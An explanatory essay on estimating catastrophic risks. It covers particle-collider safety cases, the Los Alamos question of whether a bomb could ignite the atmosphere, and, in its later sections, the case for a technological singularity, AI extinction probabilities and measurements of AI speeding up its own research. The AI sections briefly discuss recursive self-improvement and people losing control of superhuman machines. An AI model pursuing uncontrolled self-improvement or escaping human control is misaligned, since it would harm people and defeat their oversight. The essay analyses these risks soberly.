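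Allowing for error in an estimate of one in a billion nearly always raises it, because almost any other probability is higher. The same applies to a report's claim that a catastrophe is impossible, since the report has shown only that the probability is zero if its argument is sound, or P(X|A) = 0. In 1999, for example, when newspapers asked whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State replied that there was "no chance" of it, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999).

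### How arguments fail, and how often

To make P(A) easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by deciding which planets to include and what positions and masses to give them, and then calculates a path. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then:

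P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is their example of a failed theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Kelvin's model was also at fault because it assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, which his former assistant John Perry challenged in 1895.

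The Castle Bravo test is a clearer case of a failed model. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the effects of lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts who knew the work was dangerous, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the error.

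The usual example of a calculation error is the Mars Climate Orbiter. NASA lost this spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. From these figures, they suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable guess for the chance of a mistake in one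 simple calculation.

This evidence shows that careful people make mistakes far more often than once in a billion attempts, which is enough for the argument. But it is a poor guide to P(¬A) for any particular report, because most rounding errors change nothing important and a famous safety report gets more hostile readers than an ordinary paper. P(¬A) also depends on what counts as a flaw. If every slip counts, P(¬A) is large, but P(X|¬A) stays close to the report's own figure because most slips are harmless. If only fatal errors count, P(¬A) is smaller and P(X|¬A) may be much larger. A group will greatly overstate the risk if it counts every slip when estimating P(¬A) but assumes a fatal error when estimating P(X|¬A).

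### The safety case for the Brookhaven collider

Brookhaven's new machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Critics had feared three outcomes. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change called vacuum decay that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or they might make a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would turn every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself.

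Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review these fears. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found the black hole scenario absurd on basic physics, since gravity between the colliding particles would be far too weak. A strangelet would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps carried a negative charge, and the collider could make one. The physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely.

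They also used the cosmic-ray argument, which doesn't rely on theory alone. Fast particles from space have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If natural collisions have never set off vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The Moon has also survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

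The comparison with the Moon has a weakness. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies onward at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, three physicists associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. They reasoned that slow strangelets made this way would end up inside new stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so they put the risk from RHIC below about 2 in a billion per year.

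Ord and colleagues count roughly 30 steps in that analysis. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the analysis was supposed to rule out.

The comparison is a fair warning about the number, but it can mislead readers about the danger. Two in a billion was an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk could have been zero. An error in one of the 30 steps would invalidate the limit but would not be evidence for strangelets. Critics soon found such an error when they pointed out that a strangelet might last long enough to do damage in a laboratory but decay before it reached a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described loopholes of this kind and noted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues accepted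 in their revised review that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both the Moon argument and the star argument. They added that those assumptions, even if true, would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

### What survival can prove

There is another problem with the popular version of the cosmic-ray argument, which is that if such collisions were dangerous, we wouldn't be here, as the physicist Wesley Smith told UW–Madison's news service. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, written when RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) pointed out that any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous the collisions were. Suppose that natural collisions destroy 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets before anyone on them learns physics. The physicists on the remaining planet will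 look back on billions of years without a disaster, just as physicists in a safe universe would, so they cannot tell from their planet's history which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence leaves out every case where things went wrong because nobody is left to observe it.

The main objection is that being alive is itself evidence. All 1,000 planets have physicists in the safe universe, but only one does in the dangerous universe, so a person who is alive should favour the safe universe by a thousand to one. The philosopher John Leslie compared this to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and survives because they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Someone who accepts the selection effect will answer that the prisoner existed before the shots,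 whereas no particular person was waiting to be born on one of the planets. Philosophers have not settled the question, and the two views differ by a factor of a thousand in this example, so a safety case should not depend on either.

Assessments can usually avoid this selection effect by using evidence from places whose destruction people would have lived to see, as Tegmark and Bostrom recommend. Examples include the survival of the other planets in the solar system and of stars more than 10 billion years old. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues based the case against strangelets mainly on theory, with supporting evidence from the Moon and distant stars, so the selection effect barely weakened that case. It mattered far more for vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would kill its observers at the moment it became visible. Ord and colleagues cite the episode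 as a flaw in an argument pivotal to RHIC's approval, which is true of vacuum decay but somewhat overstates the problem with the review as a whole.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than RHIC to cause one, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the collider's risk below one in a trillion per year.

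This correction may also have been flawed. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent argues that the Earth's late formation is not evidence about dangers that can only strike a planet once it exists. That is right for strangelets and asteroids, but vacuum decay would wipe out a region of space whether or not it had any planets yet. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument therefore still seems to hold in the case where they most needed it. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On its most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only 10, not 1,000. The one-in-a-trillion estimate therefore depends on an assumption that has much more than a one in a trillion chance of being wrong.

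None of this applies to accidents that leave witnesses. A reactor meltdown or a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would still appear in the records, so the only weakness of a record without such accidents is that it is short.

### Three lines of defence for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, reaches much higher energies than RHIC, which raised the worry that it might create black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them, under certain assumptions about hidden dimensions of space. In 2003 a CERN review concluded that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists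 widely accept but have never observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it.

For CERN's next review, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built a safety case that did not depend on black holes evaporating. It has three parts, each of which applies if the one before it fails.

1. **Black holes decay.** If colliding particles can make a black hole, quantum theory implies that it can turn back into particles, and almost instantly. This holds even if Hawking's original derivation was faulty.
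2. **Stable black holes would keep their electric charge.** Most would start out charged. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, which have both survived. To be dangerous, a black hole would need some way to lose its charge without decaying, although the two processes depend on similar physics.
3. **Stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly or would have destroyed visible stars.** Neutral black holes from cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, while some from the LHC might stay. Their growth depends on the distance below which hidden dimensions strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, they would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that consumed white dwarfs, which are very dense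 stars, and astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The two ranges in the third part overlap, so every distance falls within at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars, so that errors in the growth rates would tend to overstate the danger. They concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), adopted their argument and estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme of collisions on Earth about 100,000 times.

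Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not consider it conclusive. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the case were flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

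There is a substantive argument that P(X|¬A) is low, though it does not yield a number. Even if physicists were wrong about white dwarfs, a catastrophe would still require several unlikely things to be true together, including that hidden dimensions exist and that black holes do not decay. Johnson also recounts that physicists had to replace or reinforce their argument twice in nine years, so P(¬A) was high, but the conclusion survived each time, which suggests that P(X|¬A) was low. This evidence is weaker because much the same community reached the conclusion each time.

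### Physicists judging their own experiments

John Ellis, a CERN theorist and one of the reviewers, told Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", although the public had a right to see CERN show that its machine was safe. Four of the five scientists who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, whereas all but one of the 2003 panel had come from outside CERN. CERN replied that the work had passed peer review and that a committee of scientists from other institutions had endorsed it.

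Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, shows what can happen when physicists assess risk without risk specialists. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the four physicists wrote that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected. By then, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of that version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it in 2003. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their own limit made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but the limit was compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. Kent multiplied their limit for the ten-year experiment by the world's population and got at most 120 expected deaths, though De Rújula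 called that kind of multiplication absurd.

Kent's own paper, which was about other people's carelessness with numbers, overstated the weakest Brookhaven limit by a factor of two. He corrected the figure 12 years later, in 2015, after Johnson queried it. The error made no difference to his argument.

The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero was more worried about his colleagues' candour than their arithmetic. In *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (2001), he reports that most of those he talked to seemed more concerned about public relations than about stating the facts objectively. Some disliked the idea of outsiders supervising physicists, yet insisted that biologists needed supervision because the dangers of genetic engineering were real. He still trusted their unanimous view that RHIC was safe, but he thought they had made too little effort to quantify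 the risk. He also wanted reviews to happen before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling was unthinkable. Both he and Kent wanted assessors with no stake in the experiment, but such people are hard to find because, by CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists use its machines.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Wartime physicists at Los Alamos faced a similar question under greater pressure. They wondered whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations in 1946 as report LA-602, a year after the first bombs.

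They compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes them as saying that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was about 1.6 at its lowest, but only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach. In any bomb big enough to reach them, a further effect would increase the losses.

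A safety factor is in some ways more useful than a probability, because it shows a critic how large a mistake would have to be before it mattered. In the Castle Bravo test, eight years after LA-602, designers from the same laboratory underestimated the energy from reactions between light nuclei by a factor of two to four. An error that large would have used up the smallest safety factor in LA-602, though not the extra protection from the limited size of the bombs. According to Kent, LA-602 noted a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

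The number that people remember comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nothing in LA-602 could produce such a figure. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, about the number. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

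### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues might seem to be doing what Compton did, since P(X|¬A) is a guess. They admit that it is usually the hardest term to estimate. In the first example, where the report says one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the guess decides almost everything:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall chance of catastrophe |
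|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

They reply that even crude estimates are enough to show when a tiny figure is unreliable. This answers anyone who takes one in a billion at face value, because that person must claim either that the argument is almost infallible or that the catastrophe would be almost as unlikely if the argument were wrong. The reply does not justify replacing one in a billion with one in a million. A group that uses the formula should publish its guess for P(X|¬A) and its reasons, since that is what its critics will need to dispute.

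Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and Calogero remarks that every breath carries some nonzero probability of doing so. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils but less well for polywater, the supposed new form of water, because somebody had described a mechanism, which was wrong. Deciding which mechanisms are plausible takes scientific judgement, which the formula cannot supply. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection does not apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

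The researchers who proposed this method accept that they may have made a mistake themselves, and they calculate the effect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should believe the report's figure of one in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that the answer is one in a million still brings the overall figure to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that doubts about the formula make little difference. Doubts about the numbers put into the formula matter more, because if P(X|¬A) is really one in a million, the one-in-a-million answer was wrong to begin with.

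### Reducing the chance of error

Having other people repeat the work is the simplest remedy, and Ord and colleagues think it is the most effective one for many of these errors. It works best on calculations, can expose a bad model if the second team builds its own, and does little about a mistaken theory that both teams believe. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) built their own model in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, which studied a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They improved the method for calculating how many black holes the Earth would trap, and considered natural processes for producing black holes that earlier studies had left out.

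Reviewers can also all miss the same error. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units failed violently in a test because its designers had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of the laboratory that built it. Johnson recounts that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. Calogero proposed giving a rival team the job of proving the experiment dangerous, which is one way to get reviewers who look for different problems.

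A second argument for the same conclusion can help much more than rechecking the first, if the two do not share assumptions. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and they are fully independent, both will fail one time in a million. But if half of each argument's risk comes from a shared assumption, both will fail about one time in 2,000, and the second argument has only halved the risk. Reactor engineers have the same problem with backup generators that draw on one fuel tank. Calogero had to explain to an eminent colleague that one cannot simply multiply the small probabilities from theory by those from cosmic rays. If theory says that a ball drawn from a box has a 1 in 2 chance of being black, and past draws also suggest 1 in 2, the chance is still 1 in 2, not 1 in 4.

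Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are partly independent by this standard. The arguments about charged black holes and dense stars both assume that cosmic rays make the same objects as the LHC, so both would be weaker if that assumption were wrong. The argument that black holes decay does not need that assumption, and the evidence from old white dwarfs would still count if physicists were wrong about decay.

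## Judging scenarios without precedent, such as a technological singularity

The physicists who reviewed particle colliders could compare them with billions of years of cosmic rays. Experts have no such comparison for a technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which machines improve machines too fast for people to predict or control the changes. An expert group must therefore start with the argument for expecting a singularity and identify which parts anyone can check.

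### The argument and its premises

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000.

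The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named the technological singularity. In a 1983 essay that Klainerman (2026) quotes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he predicted "a kind of singularity", after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was mainly interested in a limit on prediction. Novelists cannot write convincingly about characters much cleverer than themselves, and he thought forecasters would face the same limit.

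The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument as premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
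3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a war or a decision not to build them. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people choosing to stop.

The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers of the first. But if the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, no generation ever exceeds the original designers by more than about 21 percent.

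People use the word "singularity" for at least three claims: that growth in AI ability will accelerate, that machines will far exceed human ability, and that humans will be unable to predict what follows. Any of these could be true without the others. Machines might far exceed people after a century of steady progress, and progress might accelerate for three years and then stall. People might also predict the outcome of a much more able machine's actions without predicting each action, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make.

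None of the three claims includes a prediction of harm. If Vinge was right that nobody can predict what happens after the singularity, his argument undermines confident predictions of extinction as much as those of abundance. A group should ask its experts for separate probabilities of acceleration, far-superhuman machines and catastrophe.

### How much depends on one exponent

A simple equation shows why informed people disagree so much about acceleration. Let x be the ability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that it grows like this:

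dx/dt = kx^(1+e)

The growth rate at any moment is kx^e. If e is zero, the rate stays at k for ever and ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If e is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time ability quadruples. If e is negative, each improvement makes the next one slower. When e is positive, the solution is:

x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − ekt

Here x₀ is the starting level. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = x₀^(−e)/(ek), when x becomes infinite. The table uses x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05, so growth starts at 5 percent a year.

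| e | Ability after 10 years | After 20 years | After 39 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.9 | Never |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.0 | Never |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 1,600 | 40 years |

After ten years the highest figure is only 14 percent above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. So a forecaster with a decade of good data might still be unable to tell whether the singularity will come 40 years after the start, 200 years after it, or never.

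Ability has no natural unit, so e depends on the choice of scale, which makes it even harder to measure. If researchers recorded x² instead of x, e would halve, although the date when x reaches infinity would stay the same. If they recorded the logarithm of x, exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

No physical quantity reaches infinity. Computers need chips, electricity and time, and as x rises, something the equation leaves out becomes scarce. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this type, with e close to 1, to the history of world population. Their paper in *Science*, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, was named after the date on which the equation predicted an infinite population. The curve fitted the past well, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, and the population was a little over 8 billion when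 the date passed.

The equation is still useful for thinking about warning time. With e at 0.5, ability reaches 100 times its starting level after 36 years and 10,000 times after 39.6 years. Whether a physical limit stops growth at the lower level or the higher one would hardly change the date of the upheaval, but it would change its size a hundredfold. The equation can't be used to find where that limit is, and it has no term for harm.

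### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad, the philosopher whose figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to about 1 in 5 million, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will get better at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little.

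One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping up the growth in chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the same figures can also support runaway growth. Density doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of density took only about a fifth of a doubling in effort. If machines did the research, and their number rose in line with chip density, effort would grow about five times as fast as needed to keep up the growth in density. On those assumptions, e is well above zero.

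The assumptions are generous, because chip research also needs factories and experiments. This is Thorstad's bottleneck objection, which is harder to answer. If machines do nine-tenths of a project instantly but the other tenth is spent waiting for experiments, the project goes only ten times faster, however capable the machines are. Defenders reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. And a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, enough to worry a government even if it is not an intelligence explosion.

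Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. But each 400-point difference in chess ratings multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. The evidence therefore partly reflects the choice of scale. His argument from physical limits is stronger, since transistors cannot shrink for ever, though nobody knows how much better software could get on existing chips.

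Chalmers supports the assumption of proportionate gains mainly by arguing that small differences between designers can have large effects. His example is Turing, whose brain was not very different from an average one, yet who helped to invent the computer. One case from human history is weak evidence for a rule that has to hold through many generations of machines.

The mathematician Klainerman wrote a sceptical essay in October 2026, during a run of AI proofs of famous problems. He accepts that AI systems can now improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but argues that improving components under human direction is very different from a self-sustaining process. He compares this with chemistry, where researchers can make many of a cell's components but cannot assemble them into a living cell. He also asks what measure of success a machine could have optimised to get from Newton's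 mechanics to general relativity. His essay is a good reason to ask for evidence that AI can do research unassisted, but the cell analogy does not show that such research is far off. He also expects humans to keep producing the major new ideas in AI, which is itself a forecast without a tested method behind it.

Thorstad's argument leaves e unknown. It gives a group enough reason not to treat an intelligence explosion as the default, but no strong reason to put the probability near zero.

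### Can anyone put a probability on extinction?

Even a good estimate of e would not give the chance that AI kills everyone. To estimate that chance, a forecaster can draw on past cases, theory or personal judgement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these produces a number reliable enough for governments to use. They reposted the essay in October 2026 on their site, AI as Normal Technology, and added an introduction in which they call current estimates "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

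To estimate a risk from past frequency, an analyst needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases to count. Car insurers have good ones, and switching between them might change a driver's estimated risk by 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's technology.

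Experts can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Experts have no comparable physical theory for AI, because the unknowns include what companies and governments will do.

Experts must then rely on judgement. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he explains that he does not mean the figure to be precise, but to convey that the most basic disputes are still open. But open disputes do not by themselves imply a chance of 50 percent. If three independent events each have a 50 percent chance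 of going badly, the chance of disaster is 12.5 percent if all three must go badly and 87.5 percent if any one is enough. Other people's judgements vary even more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher and lower estimates of AI extinction risk differed by at least a factor of 100.

A forecaster's track record can show whom to believe about elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that it is of little help with very unlikely events. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell reliably from their scores which was better.

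That figure exaggerates the difficulty. If the two forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, and a tester who picked only rare events would need about 1,000. About 300 comparable cases are enough to tell a risk of 1 percent from a risk of one in a million, if the event happens in none of them. But nobody will ever have 300 comparable cases of possible extinction by AI, so the conclusion holds.

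They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and forecasters lose far more for calling an event impossible when it happens than for giving it a slightly high probability when it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor count averaging as another possible source of inflation, because a forecaster who finds 1 in 10,000 and 10 percent equally plausible will report about 5 percent. However, the average is the right number for calculating expected loss, and Ord and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to correct the risk estimates for colliders.

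Their political argument does not depend on this arithmetic. They say a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts AI because of a 10 percent estimate has to explain that estimate to the people who lose from the restriction, but the forecaster has not given her an explanation.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both statements depend on a view of how large the risk is and what would change it. The reply also defends forecasts as a way to track opinion. Metaculus users put the chance of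 a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it happened. That was a success, but the question had a deadline and was answered within months, and forecasts of extinction can't be tested that way.

A government that sets aside every probability estimate and lets development continue has still chosen to accept the risk, whatever its size. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, an earlier name for Narayanan and Kapoor's site. He asked why, if the risk could be either high or negligible, policies should have to be helpful only in the negligible case. Their answer, in a note to the essay, is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule about who has to justify coercion, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They are right that a minister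 should not defer to an unsupported estimate of 10 percent, but the same applies to an unsupported claim that the risk is negligible.

### The record of AI predictions

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have a longer record than forecasts of extinction, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they could not.

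In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. They found little evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everybody else's, which many people have since quoted as proof that expertise is useless for predicting AI.

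That last finding, a famous result about the unreliability of experts, was a mistake that stood for four years. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had read a spreadsheet column as marking experts, but it recorded how people had reached their predictions. Both agreed that this was an error.

The clustering survives the correction, and it is a reason to distrust a date that comes with no working. It does not show that human-level AI is always 20 years away, because a long run of premature predictions is what the record would look like whether the event was 10 years off or 1,000. Forecasters have lately erred in the other direction as well. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a prominent AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected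 AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An outside review of one company put the figure considerably higher. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Researchers can now partly measure Good's feedback loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is accelerating its own development.

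The main measurement is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In the findings that Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the increase.

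METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff, in informal polls, said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and a company does not necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. Even if the real gain for individuals were half as large, a sixfold gain for them and a twofold gain for the company would suggest that something other than staff time was limiting research, as Thorstad would expect. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in that finding, and its understanding changed several times during the review.

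The estimate of a doubling is fairly uncertain. Infobae reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

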